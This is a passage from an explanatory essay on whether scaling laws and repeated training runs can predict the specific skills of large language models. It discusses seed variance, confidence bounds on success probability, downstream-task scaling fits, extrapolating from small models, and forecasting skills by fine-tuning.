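Averaging reduces the variation much less if skills tend to be learned or missed together. The table gives the standard deviation of the average for different numbers of skills and degrees of correlation.

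| Correlation between skills | 10 skills | 100 skills | 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.301 |

If the correlation between skills is 0.1, the standard deviation can't fall below 0.134 however many skills the test covers. Skills could be correlated because they share a component. For example, if a copying head forms late in one run, that run may be late to learn everything that depends on copying. A run that breaks down, like the two unstable Pythia runs, may also lose several skills at once.

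The correlation can also be negative, which makes the average easier to predict. Among Weber and colleagues' 50 networks, those that did better on long sequences tended to do worse on repeated symbols, with a correlation of −0.71. If two skills like the one above had that correlation, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.30 if they were independent. None of the repeated-run studies above measured how strongly skills correlate across runs of a large language model.

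The HellaSwag scores suggest that, in real models, few of the skills on a broad benchmark depend on chance at any one size. If only five of the 100 skills had even odds and every run agreed on the rest, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.01, or one percentage point. That is within the range that Madaan and colleagues measured on most of their tests.

Even when average performance is predictable, replacing one model with another can change many specific abilities. Suppose a model has each of 100 skills with probability 0.5 at one size and 0.6 at a larger size, independently across skills and models. The smaller model will have about 50 skills and the larger one about 60, but the larger one will typically have gained about 30 and lost about 20. A scaling fit would predict the net gain of ten quite accurately, but users who relied on a lost skill would find the larger model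 worse at it.

### What a few runs reveal about the odds

To forecast a single run, a developer needs the success probability p, and a handful of runs says little about it. If n runs all lack a skill, the chance of that happening was (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a single training run fails to learn a skill, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that a run learns it is 0.95, so a skill that 19 runs in 20 would learn can still be missing from the first model trained. After ten failures in ten runs, the bound is still 0.26. A single success is equally uninformative, because it rules out only success probabilities below 0.05.

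Mixed results don't give a much better estimate of how likely a run is to succeed. Seven of the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs got all of Baherwani and colleagues' copying prompts right, which is compatible with a probability anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Repeating a run also takes a lot of computing. Madaan and colleagues trained each of their 7-billion-parameter models on 256 A100 chips for about 60 hours, or 15,300 hours of chip time. The table shows how much computing it would take to narrow down the odds that a model of that size has a skill, if every run lacked it.

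| Runs, all without the skill | 95% upper bound on the success probability | Cost in A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 15,300 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 153,000 |
| 59 | 0.05 | 900,000 |
| 299 | 0.01 | 4.6 million |

A developer could instead spend the money for ten training runs on one larger model. If training data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so ten runs at 7 billion parameters take about as much compute as one run at 22 billion. Most developers would rather have the larger model, which is sensible if they care mainly about general performance.

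### How fits for particular tasks have fared

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets and joined two scaling fits together. The first predicts loss L from the training compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter M. The second predicts the average error rate on a set of tasks from the loss:

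L = E + (a · M^η + b · M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

Err = ε − k · exp(−γL)

E is the lowest loss the model could reach, and the other constants come from fitting the data. Gadre and colleagues fitted the second curve to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used the pair to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute as all the fitted models together. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the model's actual error rate.

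| Training data | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA (school science) | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The curve predicts the average error rate across tasks very accurately, but not the error rates on individual tasks. If a model gets 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative miss of 80% means the curve predicted either 54% or 6%. Overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others in the average.

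The best figure, 0.05%, probably overstates the method's precision. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error on the same average rose to 10.64%. They also used only the 17 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had already scored 10 points above chance. This excluded skills that small models lack, which are the hardest to forecast, although the researchers report that adding tasks near chance level, such as MMLU, did not undermine their results. Even loss predictions often failed for models trained on C4, which is mostly English, and tested on computer code.

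Gadre and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size, amount of data and dataset, 104 in all, so their results can't separate errors in the curve from luck in the run. For HellaSwag, though, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the curve must have had the wrong shape. The ten models that Madaan's team trained got about 30% of the questions wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. At that error rate, even the curve's smallest HellaSwag miss in the table would be nearly 8 points.

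Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason that scaling curves predict poorly on multiple-choice tests. A model's probability for the correct answer usually rises steadily with compute, but its accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1.0% and the strongest wrong option 0.8%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. It answers correctly. A larger model that gives these options 2.0% and 2.5% has twice the probability for the right answer but gets the question wrong.

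To measure the effect, they took five families of released models and calculated, for each question, the correlation between a model's score and the compute used to train it. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, the share fell to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it again. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Using the Brier score, which also gives partial credit, didn't help, so replacing pass/fail marks with a smoother score isn't always enough to make a task predictable.

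Those models differed in size and training length, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not train repeated runs. Their explanation doesn't depend on chance, because it would hold even if the probabilities of the wrong answers changed with scale in exactly the same way in two runs. The ten Pythia runs at each size could help to show whether those probabilities also vary more between seeds than the probability of the right answer does.

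In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen 17. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to fit.

The choice of text used to measure loss could also change the conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve sooner on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. They also compared Gadre's models with DataDecide models on ten tasks shared by both projects. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes/no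 questions, had no visible trend in the DataDecide models, which covered too narrow a range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues trained no new models, and their 200 DataDecide checkpoints include only one for each combination of size, dataset and training step, so their study doesn't separate chance from curve shape either. If a skill arrives by chance, a single run per size will often show a sudden jump, or a larger model that lacks a skill a smaller one had. That would produce some of the irregular patterns they found. But changing the answer options can also change the pattern, and the two projects differed in such details.

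### When loss is enough

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as their training data are the same. They base this on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who reported that it held across changes in model size, architecture and training settings. To check the claim, Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the activations. On several tasks, including ARC Easy, the scores of both designs followed the same trend when plotted against loss.

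Equal loss probably does not always mean equal capability, so a forecast for the average run may not hold for each run of the same recipe. The eight runs in *Physics of Language Models* are evidence of exceptions, since they had stable perplexity but uneven benchmark scores. The check of this rule covered only tasks on which very small models already show some ability, and it would miss a narrow skill that changes the loss by 0.00003 nats. Lourie and colleagues say that loss is a sufficient guide for improving a model but not for predicting its capabilities.

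Scaling fits are also limited in how well they predict loss. One study made several independent fits, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near those sizes but spread apart when extended much further, mainly because their estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely.

These runs differed in hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and the researchers fitted the curve to the best configurations, so it describes a well-tuned run rather than an average one. They could not get a usable curve with 4 or 16 configurations per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who trains one large model with reasonable settings is therefore likely to land fairly close to the predicted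 loss, but these results don't show how often a run at those settings learns a particular skill.

### Estimating the odds from small models

Repeated runs are practical only at small sizes, so a developer could measure the success probability there and extrapolate it. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, when data grow in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. By the same rule, the 15,300 hours for one of the 7B runs would be enough for 100 runs at 700 million parameters.

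However, the extrapolation is sensitive to chance in the smaller runs. Take skill B from the earlier table, which half of all runs learn at 1 billion parameters. About 1 run in 100 would learn it at 100 million parameters and 8 in 100 at 300 million. A natural way to extrapolate from these two figures is to draw a straight line through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), plotted against the logarithm of model size. The line gives a success probability of 48% at 1 billion parameters, close to the true 50%. But if 2 of 100 runs at 100 million parameters succeed instead of 1, the line gives 30%. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 succeeds, and then the researcher can't draw the line.

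Those 200 small runs would take as much compute as ten runs at 1 billion parameters. The ten larger runs would measure the odds directly, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Small models save compute only when the target model is much larger, which is also when extrapolating from them is least reliable.

A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape. In the addition task, the odds were zero below a threshold size, so no number of runs below that size would have revealed the later rise. In the counting task, the odds fell over part of the range.

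The variance between runs can also rise and then fall. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict numerical quantities from 10 to 2,000 examples, with 50 runs at each amount of data. For some methods, the variance of the score peaked at an intermediate amount. At the peak on one dataset, a single run came within 10% of the average only 5.9% of the time. Each run also drew a new sample of examples, so the seed was not the only cause, and these networks are far simpler than language models. Still, a developer who measured little variation at two sizes couldn't be sure that variation was also low at sizes between or beyond them.

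### Fine-tuning to find a skill early

Another way to predict whether a larger model will have a skill is to fine-tune small models on it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried this for tasks on which current models do no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning can make a skill appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models with varying amounts of data and fit a formula that predicts the scale at which the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

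They tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (whether sentences are grammatical). In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. If data grow in proportion to parameters, four times the compute means a model twice as large. That is enough for a cautious increase in size, but less than the 20-fold increase in compute in Gadre and colleagues' test.

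The method estimates the model size at which a skill appears, not the probability that a model of a given size will have it. A developer will usually have only one small model of each size to fine-tune, and if that model missed something the skill depends on, the forecast could place the skill at too large a size. Repeating the pretraining of the small models would show how much the forecast depends on chance, and would take far less compute than repeating the large run.

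Fine-tuning is more informative than a scaling fit about a model that already exists. If a model has failed to learn a skill, briefly training it on that skill can show whether it is close to having it or would need much more practice. The developer may keep the fine-tuned version if the skill is useful. If the skill is harmful, a quick gain is a warning that someone else with access to the weights could bring it out. In both cases the developer must already know which skill to look for and have examples of it.

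### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, a developer no longer needs the odds that the model has a skill, because a short test can usually show whether it does. When models with the skill answer 90% of questions correctly and models without it answer 5%, ten questions are enough. With a pass mark of six, a model with the skill fails about once in 600 tries, and a model without it almost never passes.

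Testing also takes little compute. Evaluating one checkpoint on all 13 of Madaan and colleagues' benchmarks took eight chips an average of 3.5 hours, or 28 chip-hours, which is about 0.2% of the compute used in a training run. Testing all 21 checkpoints they saved from a run would take less than 4%. A developer can therefore watch for skills throughout a run, although a skill that appears suddenly may go unnoticed until the next test.

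### Deciding before the model exists

Before most of these experiments, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described loss on a broad range of text as predictable, but specific capabilities, inputs and outputs as unpredictable. They argue that predictable loss, together with the useful capabilities that appear as models grow, encourages rapid development, while the unpredictability makes it hard for developers to foresee what will happen when people use the model. Chance differences between runs are one more reason to expect surprises, and more data points on the scaling curve would not remove those differences.

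A developer could reply that planning needs only averages. The decision to pay for a larger model depends on whether it will be better overall, and Gadre and colleagues' results suggest that average performance over many tasks can be predicted from much smaller runs. This average varies little from one run to the next, so the forecast also holds for a single model. If that model lacks an important ability, the developer will find out by testing it and can often fix the problem in post-training.

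That reply is convincing for general usefulness. It is less convincing for skills that matter individually, because a harmful ability doesn't become harmless when the model is weaker elsewhere. If a model has an independent 5% chance of acquiring each of 20 harmful skills, the chance that it acquires at least one is 64%. The average forecast looks more reassuring, since the expected number is only one and the best guess for any particular skill is that the model won't have it.

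Some precautions also have to be in place before there is anything to test. Schaeffer and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which says that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. If a skill would require tighter security around the weights, the developer needs that security when the skill appears, which may be partway through training. A forecast that the skill is unlikely justifies less preparation only if the developer has some basis for the probability, and a single earlier model without the skill is compatible with a probability as high as 95%.

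Hundreds of benchmarks may be enough to estimate a model's general ability, but they also leave out rare skills that no one has written questions for, and ordinary loss is the least useful guide to these skills. Low scores can also be misleading. Some of the Qwen copies scored close to zero on MMLU because they did not answer in the required format, so a developer relying on those scores would underestimate what the models knew.

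The refusal patterns that Chang and colleagues measured illustrate that a test result applies only to the model tested. A developer who trains a replacement has to run the narrow tests again, even if the loss and the broad benchmark scores have not changed.
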